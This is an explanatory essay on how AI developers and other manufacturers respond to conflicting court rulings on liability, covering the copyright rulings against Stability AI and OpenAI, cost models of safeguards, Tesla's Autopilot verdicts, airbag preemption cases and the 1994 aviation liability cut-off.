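In November 2025, two European courts disagreed within a week about whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. On 4 November, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. On 11 November, in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. It held that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters are a reproduction, even though no one can read them there directly. It also held that OpenAI, rather than the user who typed the prompt, was responsible when ChatGPT repeated the lyrics.

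The courts disagreed partly because the evidence differed. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts, while Getty accepted that its images were not stored in Stable Diffusion's parameters. Getty had also dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. But the London judge reasoned that something that has never stored a copy cannot itself be a copy, and a Munich judge might not have accepted that the model stored no copies. Both decisions came from first-instance courts and were open to appeal.

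### Actual conflicts and expected ones

Courts have given different answers to the same legal question in cases about harm to reputation or copyright. Courts in Georgia and Delaware seem to differ on whether a reader must have believed a false statement. Courts in Georgia and Munich differ on how far a developer can rely on users to check its model's answers, and courts in Munich and London differ on whether a model can be a copy. Courts have not yet disagreed about deaths and shootings, where *Garcia* is the only substantive ruling on the main questions. Because that case settled, no higher court will review the ruling.

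Developers are therefore reacting mostly to reasonable forecasts of conflict between courts. *Tarasoff* and *Boynton* already conflict, and states' rules on fault and damages differ. The first direct conflict over a death could come from the Florida State University motions, if that court holds that ChatGPT is not a product. The Adams and Soelberg cases might produce another, with two courts examining the same chat logs.

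The states' suits offer a cleaner comparison because eight judges will read largely identical complaints, from the same lawyers, about the same conduct by the same company. If their rulings differ, the facts will explain very little of the difference, and OpenAI will learn how much outcomes depend on each state's statute and how much on the judge.

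## What should a firm do, in theory, when courts disagree?

In economic models of liability, a firm that must pay for the injuries its product causes will keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in payments. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) starts with accidents where only the injurer's care affects the risk, then adds the victim's care and how much of the risky activity takes place. Disagreement between courts complicates the firm's calculation because a developer usually pays for safety once for all its users, but pays for harm only where a court orders it to.

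### Ten states and one safeguard

A firm that sells one product in many states has a yearly cost of

safety spending + legal spending + the sum, over all states, of (injuries × chance of paying for each × average payment).

A firm's total cost is its safety spending plus its expected liability. A safeguard pays for itself if it lowers expected liability by more than it costs. That reduction is the firm's marginal incentive to add the safeguard, and it can be small even where courts grant large awards.

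Suppose a product sells in ten states of equal size and seriously injures ten people a year in each. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would cut that to four per state. Each injury does $2 million of harm. Courts in three states make the firm pay that amount for every injury, and courts in the other seven never make it pay. The firm can also halve its payments by spending $10 million a year on lawyers, experts and lobbying.

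| What the firm does | Safety | Legal spending | Payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $60m | $60m |
| Safeguard | $30m | $0 | $24m | $54m |
| Legal spending | $0 | $10m | $30m | $40m |
| Both | $30m | $10m | $12m | $52m |

Without the legal option, the firm builds the safeguard, because spending $30 million saves it $36 million in payments. With only two liable states it does not, because building costs $46 million in total and doing nothing costs $40 million. The safeguard would prevent the same 60 injuries a year, worth $120 million, in both cases. Building saves the firm $12 million per liable state, so it builds only if it is liable for more than a quarter of all injuries. No American state has that share of the population (California has about 12%). But one liable state would be enough to justify a safeguard that cost $10 million.

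In this example, the low average chance of paying weakens the firm's incentive to prevent harm, and the disagreement itself has no effect. If all ten states agreed on a lenient rule that held the firm liable for 30% of injuries, its expected payments would still be $60 million and it would make the same choice. Either way, the firm saves 30 cents for every dollar of harm it prevents, so it rejects any safeguard that prevents less than about $3.33 of harm per dollar spent.

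Verdicts unrelated to safety give the firm no added reason to improve it. If juries also charged the firm $20 million a year for injuries its product did not cause, all four totals would rise by $20 million and their order would stay the same. Erratic award sizes need not weaken the incentive. If juries awarded anything from $200,000 to $10 million for the same injury, averaging $2 million, preventing an injury would still save $2 million on average.

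Legal spending reduces safety more than disagreement does. Once lawyers have halved the payments, the safeguard saves only $18 million, which is less than it costs, so the firm would add it only if more than five states held the firm liable. Larger awards could also make the safeguard worth adding. If courts in the three states doubled their awards to $4 million per injury, combining legal spending with the safeguard would cost $64 million, compared with $70 million for legal spending alone.

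The weakest assumption is that lawyers are equally useful whether or not the product is safe. In a state where juries weigh a design against its alternatives, a safeguard also helps the firm's defence. But that might not be enough to justify adding one. Even if the safeguard and the lawyers together eliminated all payments in the three states, the firm would spend $40 million, the same as with lawyers alone.

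### Separate versions and withdrawal

So far the firm has offered one product everywhere, but it could use geofencing to install the safeguard only where court outcomes make the safeguard profitable. Suppose the safeguard irritates some users and costs the firm $0.5 million of revenue in each state that has it, and that maintaining a separate version costs V a year. Leaving legal spending aside, the national safeguard now costs $59 million in total and the three-state safeguard costs $55.5 million plus V, so the firm prefers the three-state version if V is below $3.5 million. That choice saves the firm at most $3.5 million, while people in the other seven states suffer 42 more injuries a year, worth $84 million.

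That result assumes the safeguard costs $30 million no matter how many people it covers, which might be true if the main expense were research or training a filter. Other safeguards, such as human review of flagged conversations, cost more with each user. If the cost were $3 million per state, the firm would choose the three-state version whenever V was below $24.5 million. But geofencing can also improve safety. With two liable states, the firm would never build the national safeguard, but it would build a two-state version if V were below $17 million. Whether geofencing reduces safety therefore depends on what the firm would have done if it had to treat everyone alike.

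Klerman (2012), in *Personal Jurisdiction and Product Liability*, doubts that differences between states affect design, because manufacturers design for national or international markets. He thinks that even if California or New York abolished product liability, firms would be unlikely to make a less safe model just for that state. His argument is convincing for a car or a drill but less so for software, because a developer can switch a feature off based on a user's location.

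The firm could also leave the strict states. It would compare its profit in each, before liability, with the cost of staying. If it has to offer one version everywhere, the three strict states cost it $59 million a year, so it leaves all three if each earns it less than about $19.7 million in profit. If it can also use lawyers, staying costs $40 million and the threshold falls to about $13.3 million. Verdicts unrelated to safety never justify a safeguard, but they do raise the cost of staying. After withdrawal, nobody in the three states is hurt by the product or benefits from it, and the other seven lose the safeguard, so they have 70 injuries a year instead of 28.

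Klerman considers it unlikely that a manufacturer would give up a state's market to avoid lawsuits there. Withdrawal protects some companies better than others. In *World-Wide Volkswagen v. Woodson* (1980), a family bought an Audi in New York and had an accident in Oklahoma. The US Supreme Court held that Oklahoma's courts had no power over the New York dealer or the regional distributor, both of which sold only around New York. But withdrawal does not stop lawsuits in a company's home state. If the firm in the example had its headquarters in one of the strict states, and half of the people injured in the lenient states managed to sue there under its law, the firm would face liability for 65 of the 100 injuries. Its cheapest response would then be to build the safeguard and hire the lawyers, which would cost $66 million.

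### When nobody knows how much care is enough

The three liable states in the example apply strict liability. A negligence rule can give the firm a much stronger incentive to build the safeguard. If courts in those states excused any firm that had it, the firm could spend $30 million on the safeguard instead of $40 million on lawyers and payments. The incentive is strong because the safeguard would save the firm the entire $40 million, including the cost of injuries it does not prevent.

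Firms seldom know in advance which safeguards a court will consider enough. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, analysed what happens then, and a later version of the argument appeared as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They let x stand for how risky the firm's conduct is, L(x) for the expected harm to others, and F(x) for the chance that a court will find the conduct too risky. The best level for society, x*, is the point where a little more risk would benefit the firm exactly as much as it would harm everyone else. At that point, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

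[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*),

where the marks ′ mean the rate of change. If the result is positive the firm takes too little care, and if it is negative the firm takes too much.

The chance of escaping liability, 1 − F(x*), lowers the firm's expected cost of taking extra risk. F′(x*) is the rate at which extra risk raises the chance of losing in court, and it is multiplied by the full harm, L(x*), because a firm that loses pays for all of it. A more careful firm therefore pays for less harm if it loses and is also less likely to lose.

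Whether a firm takes too much or too little care depends on how far extra care lowers its chance of being found negligent. Suppose the best level of risk is ten accidents a year, each doing $2 million of harm, and a firm at that level has a 50% chance of being found negligent. Its expected payment is $10 million. If preventing one accident lowers the chance to 40%, the expected payment falls to $7.2 million. The firm saves $2.8 million by preventing $2 million of harm, so it has reason to take too much care. If preventing the accident lowers the chance only to 49%, the expected payment falls to $8.82 million. The firm then saves only about $1.2 million, so it has reason to take too little care.

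The effect of inconsistent courts on a firm's care depends on what they disagree about. If states disagree about whether a maker is liable at all, as in the ten-state example, extra care does not change the chance of paying, and the firm takes too little. If juries disagree about how much care is enough, but more care reliably persuades more of them, the firm may take too much. Calfee and Craswell showed that firms can take too much care even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. Firms are most likely to take too little when the best level of risk is close to zero, because the expected harm at that level is small and they gain little by avoiding liability for it.

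The measure of damages also changes the result. If a negligent firm paid only for the harm beyond what a careful firm would have caused, falling slightly short of the standard would cost it almost nothing, and it would have no reason to take excessive care. Comparative fault, like full damages, can lead firms to take too much or too little care, because a firm's share of the damages rises with its share of the fault.

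A popular remedy is to multiply damages to make up for the cases in which the firm escapes liability. In the ten-state example, the firm would face the full $200 million cost of its injuries if the three strict states charged 3.33 times the harm. But Calfee and Craswell found that this multiplier is right only when damages cover the extra harm alone. With full damages, it should be smaller, and sometimes below one. Craswell (1999) likewise concluded in *Deterrence and Damages* that the usual multiplier often fails to produce the best level of deterrence. American courts also could not apply it freely, because the Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* that a state may not use punitive damages to change conduct that is lawful in other states.

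Clearer law is usually better for firms and may be better for safety. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that a firm gains little from slightly adjusting its care to suit a vaguer rule, while the higher chance of trouble hurts it considerably. Large companies therefore sometimes accept a less favourable rule if it is clear. *Probabilistic Compliance* finds that firms tend to comply more when uncertainty is lower, a more definite conclusion than Calfee and Craswell reached.

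This analysis assumes that the firm cares only about its average cost. A risk-averse firm will pay extra to avoid a small chance of a disastrous verdict, and Calfee and Craswell showed that this pushes it towards more care when negligent firms pay full damages. But the firm can also reduce its risk by buying insurance, settling early or leaving a state, none of which makes the product safer. Big companies with many shareholders should in principle be nearly risk-neutral, because their investors also hold other shares. Their executives may be more risk-averse, because their jobs may depend on one trial.

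### What a firm can learn from verdicts

To use any of these formulas, a firm needs to estimate its chance of losing in each state. Verdicts are a misleading source for that estimate because so few cases produce them. Krauss (2002), in *Product Liability and Game Theory*, cites federal figures for 1996–97 showing that 1,516 of 47,221 tort cases, about 3%, were decided by a judge or jury at trial.

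Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, explained why those few are unusual. In a simple version of their argument, a case goes to trial only if

(plaintiff's estimate of winning − defendant's estimate) × award > both sides' costs of a trial.

If the award would be $2 million and a trial would cost each side $300,000, the case will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's estimate of that chance. Otherwise some settlement leaves both better off. When the evidence is overwhelming for one side, the estimates are similar and the case settles. Trials therefore come mostly from close cases, where sensible lawyers can disagree.

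Priest and Klein predicted that under certain conditions plaintiffs would win about half of all trials. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee report that most other models and the evidence do not support that figure, but that Priest and Klein were right in their central claim that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes. In *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Klerman, Lee and Liu find that close cases remain more likely to reach trial than extreme ones in a model where each side knows something the other does not. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997) found, in data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases, that individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than other plaintiffs and won less often.

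A run of conflicting verdicts is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistent courts than it seems. Two juries that reach opposite verdicts in a close case may be applying the same standard, and thousands of similar claims may have settled for predictable amounts. Similar success rates at trial are also weak evidence that states' laws are similar. If one state's law becomes much better for plaintiffs, defendants will settle cases there that they would once have fought, and the plaintiffs' success rate at trial may hardly change. The difference would appear in settlement payments, which are often confidential.

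A developer facing hundreds of similar claims also has more at stake in a single verdict than the plaintiff does, so it has good reason to settle its weakest cases and try its strongest. The public record will then make the law look more favorable to the developer than it is. Bellwether trials correct for this only partly, because the parties can still settle a chosen case before a jury hears it. The firm knows what it has paid to settle, so it can estimate its liability better than outsiders. Start-ups with no claims history have to rely more on headlines.

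### Firms that cannot pay

Liability cannot take more from a firm than it has. Shavell (2005) shows that people who could not pay for the harm they might cause will engage in risky activities too readily and take too little care. One possible remedy is to require them to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance.

In the ten-state example, suppose the firm has only $50 million and no legal option. If it does nothing, it owes $60 million and loses everything. If it builds the safeguard for $30 million, it has $20 million left but owes $24 million, so it still loses everything and the safeguard no longer benefits it. A negligence rule works better here, because if the safeguard removed all liability, the firm would spend $30 million, keep $20 million and stay in business.

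Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguish a limit set by the firm's assets from a proportional cut in its liability. Disagreement between states resembles a proportional cut because it weakens the incentive to prevent harms of every size. A limit set by assets mostly preserves the incentive to prevent accidents the firm can afford, but removes its reason to make a very large accident smaller. A small company whose chatbot is popular in all ten states would have both problems, and the most serious harms could bankrupt even the largest developers.

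One exception is that a nearly bankrupt firm may spend too much on precautions, because it would lose that money anyway if an accident happened. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this can happen when precautions make an accident less likely, but never when they only make it less severe.

### Who pays for a strict court

The courts' rules have been fixed in this example, but judges and legislators may choose them with the costs to their own residents in mind. Suppose only one of the ten states makes the firm pay, and the firm does nothing and recovers the cost by raising its price equally everywhere. Injured people in that state collect $20 million a year, of which consumers there pay $2 million and consumers in the other nine states pay $18 million.

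The law professor Michael McConnell made this argument in 1988, and Krauss developed it as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. His illustrative payoffs for two states, with state A's first, are as follows.

| | State B has a neutral rule | State B favours its own plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| **State A has a neutral rule** | 40, 40 | −10, 55 |
| **State A favours its own plaintiffs** | 55, −10 | 5, 5 |

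A gains by favouring its own plaintiffs whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore favour their own plaintiffs and end up with 5 when they could have had 40.

At least one judge openly reasoned this way. Richard Neely, a chief justice of West Virginia's highest court, wrote in a 1988 book that he had felt motivated to adjust product liability law when doing so would bring money into the state. His court then decided *Blankenship v. General Motors* (1991), in which a driver claimed that his car's design had worsened his crash injuries. Some states required the plaintiff to prove how much worse, and others put that burden on the manufacturer. The court chose the second rule, although it thought the first more sensible, because West Virginians were already paying for the plaintiff-friendly rule through car prices. It announced that in later cases of this kind it would adopt "the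 rule that is most liberal to the plaintiff" wherever the states were split.

Firms could defeat the strategy by charging more in strict states, but Krauss thinks they generally cannot, because many states apply their own law to accidents within their borders, wherever the product was bought. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federalism and Tort Reform* gives his example: if a manufacturer raised its prices in West Virginia, buyers could cross into Maryland, pay less and still have West Virginia's protection. Klerman is more optimistic, since most people live far from a state border and few would travel to save 1% or 2%. He accepts, though, that state-by-state pricing is not worth the trouble for products with little liability risk. An AI developer knows its subscribers' billing addresses and could easily vary prices by state. But people who use a free version pay nothing, so paying customers and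 investors everywhere would bear the cost of free users' claims.

Bruce Hay, another law professor, argued in 1992 that the cost-shifting partly corrects itself. Many states, including California, now choose the governing law by weighing the interests of the states involved, an approach called interest analysis. Hay expected courts using it to apply the manufacturer's home law when that law was better for the plaintiff. A state with strict law would then burden its own manufacturers in lawsuits across the country, while a state with lenient law would attract factories, so states would have a reason to limit how strict their laws are.

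Krauss answers that if Hay were right, lenient states would have adopted interest analysis to attract manufacturers. Hay himself found instead that the states that adopted it tend to favour plaintiffs. Klerman adds that Hay's argument does not extend to juries and procedure, because a plaintiff can get another state's jury only by suing there. Hay's reasoning may still apply to some extent in California, where strict rules apply to large AI developers based in the state as well as to outsiders.

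The evidence on how far courts favour their own residents is mixed. Krauss cites Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, who found bias against out-of-state companies among elected state judges but not in federal courts hearing cases between citizens of different states. *Choice of Law for Products Liability* reviewed the decided cases and concluded that courts choose the governing law much better than a selective reading suggests, without unduly favouring plaintiffs or the court's own state. Cato Institute's *Do Not Federalize Tort Law* compares liability to a retail sales tax of perhaps 2.5%, which would fall on local and outside sellers alike. That comparison fits the states' general rules better than Neely's court.

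States can also be too lenient. Klerman points out that if prices vary by state but the design does not, a state can abolish liability and get lower prices while keeping the safety that liability in other states produces. The seven lenient states in the example do this. They avoid 42 injuries a year because of a safeguard that the firm had reason to build only because of liability in the three strict states. If one of the three became lenient too, the firm would drop the safeguard in all ten.

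Klerman doubts that states would compete to abolish liability in practice. Firms only partly adjust their prices to each state's liability costs, so residents of a state that abolished liability would lose compensation without getting the full price cut. Some of that compensation, such as payment for pain and suffering, is also hard to replace with private insurance. He suggests that states' temptations to be too strict and too lenient may roughly cancel out, but concedes that it is impossible to know whether they do.

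## What did car and aircraft makers do when courts disagreed?

Carmakers and aircraft makers have sold the same designs in every American state for decades, so they have faced the choices in the ten-state example. The case closest to AI is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. In 2023, two California juries found for Tesla in lawsuits over Autopilot. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami ordered the company to pay about $243 million in another Autopilot case.

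### Why the Autopilot juries disagreed

Justine Hsu said that her Model S swerved into a kerb on a city street while on Autopilot, and that the airbag broke her jaw. Tesla replied that its manual warned drivers not to use Autopilot on city streets. A Los Angeles jury awarded her nothing in April 2023, and jurors said afterwards that Tesla had made it clear the car did not drive itself.

The other California case, *Molander v. Tesla*, concerned a Model 3 that left a highway at about 65 mph and hit a palm tree, killing the driver, Micah Lee, and badly injuring two passengers. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million. Tesla pointed out that Lee had been drinking, and said it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In October 2023 a Riverside County jury found, nine to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect.

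The Miami case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, arose from a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee was using Autopilot on a road it was not meant for, and his foot was on the accelerator.

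These plaintiffs blamed the car's design rather than a broken part. They argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers' attention properly and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla checked attention by measuring the turning force of hands on the wheel, which some owners imitated with an orange or a water bottle. A driver who ignored the alerts got a "strikeout", but could turn Autopilot back on by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee collected 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

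The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed a third, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

State law explains little of the difference. Florida, like California, accepts both tests of a defective design, and California's rules favor plaintiffs more. Jury voting rules might have mattered more, because the nine-to-three vote in Riverside County would normally not have produced a verdict in federal court.

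The evidence differed much more. The Miami jurors heard Elon Musk's claims about what Teslas could do, because Judge Beth Bloom had let the claim for punitive damages go to trial. They also heard that Tesla had mishandled data from the crashed car. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla also had some control over which cases reached juries. In 2024, just before trial, it settled a suit over the death of Walter Huang, who had been playing a game on his phone. Because Tesla can settle other cases, its two defence verdicts are not strong evidence of how juries in general see Autopilot.

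The victims differed too. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and that a driver with 67% of the fault would recover nothing in most states. If McGee had died and his family had sued, they could have collected a third of their losses in California and nothing in Texas. The same software weakness can therefore cost Tesla $43 million in compensation if the car kills a bystander, or nothing if it kills the driver. This considerably weakens Tesla's financial incentive to protect drivers from their own inattention.

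### Appeals, lobbying and settlements

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. In its motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), the company argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. It also proposed several ways to reduce the award.

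| If the courts… | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave the judgment alone | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| cap punitive damages at three times compensation | $42.6m | $127.8m | $170.4m |
| cap them at the level of compensation | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.2m |
| do that and accept Tesla's figure for compensation | $23m | $23m | $46m |
| strike out punitive damages only | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |

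Refusing the $60 million therefore pays off only if Tesla overturns the finding of liability, removes the punitive damages, or wins nearly every argument about the amount. Refusing was a big risk, though two Californian juries had encouraged it.

Judge Bloom rejected all of this in February 2026. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensation, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, which does not appear to have ruled.

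The appeal involves a direct disagreement over Florida law. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida state appeals court refused to let the family of another man killed in an Autopilot crash seek punitive damages. Tesla argues that the evidence in the two cases is materially identical, and federal judges applying state law generally have to follow the state's appeals courts. But *Banner* had not yet gone to trial, so the Eleventh Circuit could reasonably treat the Miami evidence as stronger. If it upholds the full award without convincingly distinguishing *Banner*, a victim's chance of punitive damages in Florida will depend on whether the case is in state or federal court.

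On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla by asking the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the judgment against it or at least cut the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards deter useful innovation. Florida was already suing OpenAI by then. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, an insurers' association and NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, joined in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed the same day. They warn that juries will punish any firm that offers one new safety feature for not offering three more. A bill in Florida's Senate would have limited the liability of driver-assistance makers. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

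Tesla also contests where cases go to trial. Law360's *Fla. Court Won't Halt Fatal Crash Suit During Tesla Venue Bid* describes a Florida state case in which the company appealed after failing to move the trial to a neighbouring county. The trial was only weeks away, and the judge refused to wait for the appeal.

Other cases have ended in confidential settlements. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) covers one such settlement, over the death of Johna Story, 71, who was a bystander like Benavides Leon. She had got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around a crash in blinding sun when a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, the company's more advanced system, hit her.

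In September 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla had settled with the family of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a parked fire truck in California at about 70 mph. He was driving, so a jury might well have blamed him. But the judge had let his family argue that the name "Autopilot" and some of Musk's statements misled him. That claim gives Tesla a reason to avoid a trial, because it shifts attention from the driver's mistake to why he made it.

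A newer Texas suit looks more like the Miami case. A Model 3 killed a 76-year-old woman when it crashed into her home in Katy (Stan 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). If a Texas jury copied the Miami award, the state's cap on punitive damages would probably reduce the $200 million to $1.5 million at most, even if the cap applied separately to each of two plaintiffs. This estimate relies on Tesla's description of the Miami compensation as entirely non-economic.

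### What Tesla changed, and when

Tesla has changed Autopilot's driver monitoring, its warnings and its name. The dates fit the regulators' actions better than the jury's.

In May 2021, before any Autopilot injury case had reached a jury, Tesla began using the camera inside its newer cars to detect inattentive drivers. In December 2023, after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, it recalled about two million cars. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers turned on automatic steering away from motorways, and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. An expert for the Benavides family later argued that a longer lockout for such drivers would have prevented the Key Largo crash. Tesla had adopted something close to this safeguard in the recall, six weeks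 after it won in Riverside and twenty months before it lost in Miami. Pending lawsuits may have added some pressure, but a firm reacting mainly to verdicts would be unlikely to add safeguards just after a win.

The cause of the name change is harder to identify. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla in 2022 of deceptively advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to Full Self-Driving in 2024. In December 2025 the department adopted a finding that "Autopilot" was misleading and threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state for 30 days unless the company changed its marketing. Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a standard feature in January 2026, and in February the department said that Tesla had complied.

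By then the Miami verdict was five months old. Tesla was also fighting car buyers who say it misled them about self-driving, and it has asked a federal appeals court to break up their class action (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). The verdict, the class action and the department all gave Tesla reasons to drop the name, but only the department had set a deadline. Tesla sells roughly 15,000 cars a month in California, so a 30-day suspension would have delayed about $600 million of sales, although many buyers would have waited.

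Regulators also prompted the latest engineering change. NHTSA is investigating whether Full Self-Driving fails to notice when sun glare, dust or fog blinds its cameras, an inquiry that began after Story's death. Tesla executives said in April 2026 that they had changed the cameras on older cars to address the problem.

The Chamber's prediction that liability will make firms abandon safety features has little support so far. Fortune (2025) did report that other carmakers feared huge liability if juries blamed them for reckless drivers. Tesla did take automatic steering out of its standard package, but it went on selling it as part of a Full Self-Driving subscription, which looks more like a pricing decision than a retreat. Nor is there any sign that it made Autopilot more cautious in Florida than elsewhere, although a software update could do that cheaply. (Driverless taxis are different,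 because companies have to choose the cities where they launch them.)

### Airbags and seat belts

In the 1990s, courts disagreed about airbags. People injured in cars without airbags sued, claiming the omission was a design defect. Federal appeals courts held that federal safety rules displaced these claims, while the high courts of Arizona, Indiana and New Hampshire allowed them. A carmaker's liability for the same missing airbag could therefore depend on whether it got the case into federal court.

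The US Supreme Court settled the matter in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had driven a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, DC. A 1984 federal rule required each carmaker to put passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part, in 10% of its cars for the 1987 model year, rising in steps to 100% for 1990. Airbags and seat belts that fastened themselves both counted. By five votes to four, the Court held that the regulator had deliberately chosen a gradual start and a mix of devices. A state-law duty to install airbags in every car would have defeated that plan, so federal law preempted Geier's claim.

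*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) reached the opposite result. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while sitting in a middle-row seat that had only a lap belt. Federal rules let makers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there. All eight participating justices let her family sue, because the regulator had allowed the choice mainly to save money, not to preserve variety. After *Williamson*, a federal rule that offers options blocks state claims only if preserving those options was an important aim of the rule. Tesla could not expect even that limited protection in Miami, because no federal standard governed how Autopilot should work.

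By the time the courts agreed, the rulings could no longer affect the design of new cars, only who would pay for injuries in old ones. Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring front airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year, two years before *Geier*. New cars had to have lap-and-shoulder belts in every rear seat by September 2007, well before *Williamson*.

The 1984 rule started the shift to airbags but did not require them, and many carmakers chose automatic belts because they were cheaper. Demand from buyers then made a difference. Chrysler had loudly opposed airbags under Lee Iacocca, but by 1990 it had made a driver's airbag standard on its American-built cars and advertised it. Competitors followed, many of them years before the deadline. The influence of lawsuits is the hardest to see. In a 1991 review of car-safety features, the risk analyst John Graham concluded that regulation,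 consumer demand and engineers' professional standards would probably have produced the improvements without expanded liability, although lawsuits brought some of them sooner. That seems right for airbags, because for most of the 1990s a carmaker could reasonably hope that federal judges would dismiss airbag lawsuits.

### The 18-year cut-off for small aircraft

Makers of small private planes responded to liability mainly by making fewer planes. They had to deal with every state's product liability law, and *A Policy Investigation of Product Liability* (1993) reports that rising and unpredictable liability costs were the most common explanation for an industry close to extinction. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to under 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes, and Piper went bankrupt. Avoiding the strict states would not have helped, because planes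 cross state lines and stay in service for decades, and a plaintiff could sue Cessna over anything it had built since 1927. (Recessions and a large stock of used planes probably hurt sales too.)

Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994. It bars most claims against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane is 18 years old. People can still sue if they were injured on the ground or if the maker misled the aviation regulator. Cessna returned to the market soon afterwards.

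The Act also gave economists an unusual chance to see how liability affects users. Usually, cutting a maker's liability makes the maker less careful and the user more careful, so accidents could rise or fall. But a maker cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so when a plane reaches that age, only the owner's incentive to be careful changes.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared accidents among planes above and below 18 years old, before and after the Act, allowing for age, model, year of construction and calendar year. Their 2008 working paper of the same title describes the method more fully. They drew 20,000 planes from the federal registry for 1982 to 2003, deliberately including many that had crashed, and weighted the results to match the whole fleet.

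In the working paper, the yearly chance of an accident fell by 11.2% for planes that lost liability cover, from a base of about 0.74%. A separate comparison of only planes that turned 18 after the Act gave a fall of 11.5%. The effect disappeared in a test that used 1987 as a false date for the law's passage. In the published version the fall is 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's own summary in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

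Pilots and owners appear to have become more careful once they could no longer sue. Owners kept about 5% fewer of the affected planes in active use, and the share of flying done at night fell by about two-thirds. Accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone can be used to measure precautions, if bad weather strikes careful and careless pilots alike. In that group, inspections rose by 14.5%, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

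This explanation seems doubtful, because pilots could die in a crash whether or not their families can sue Cessna afterwards. It is odd to think that losing a potential lawsuit would persuade someone to fasten a seat belt. Helland and Tabarrok partly anticipate this objection, since they did not expect large changes in serious accidents. In the working paper, the whole improvement came from minor accidents, which were only 12% of the total and appeared to fall by nearly 100%, a figure they thought too large. An improvement confined to minor accidents also fits badly with their estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year, which assumes that fatal accidents fell in line with the rest. The published version does find a fall in major accidents that involved no mechanical failure. Part of the effect also comes from people flying less, which is itself a loss.

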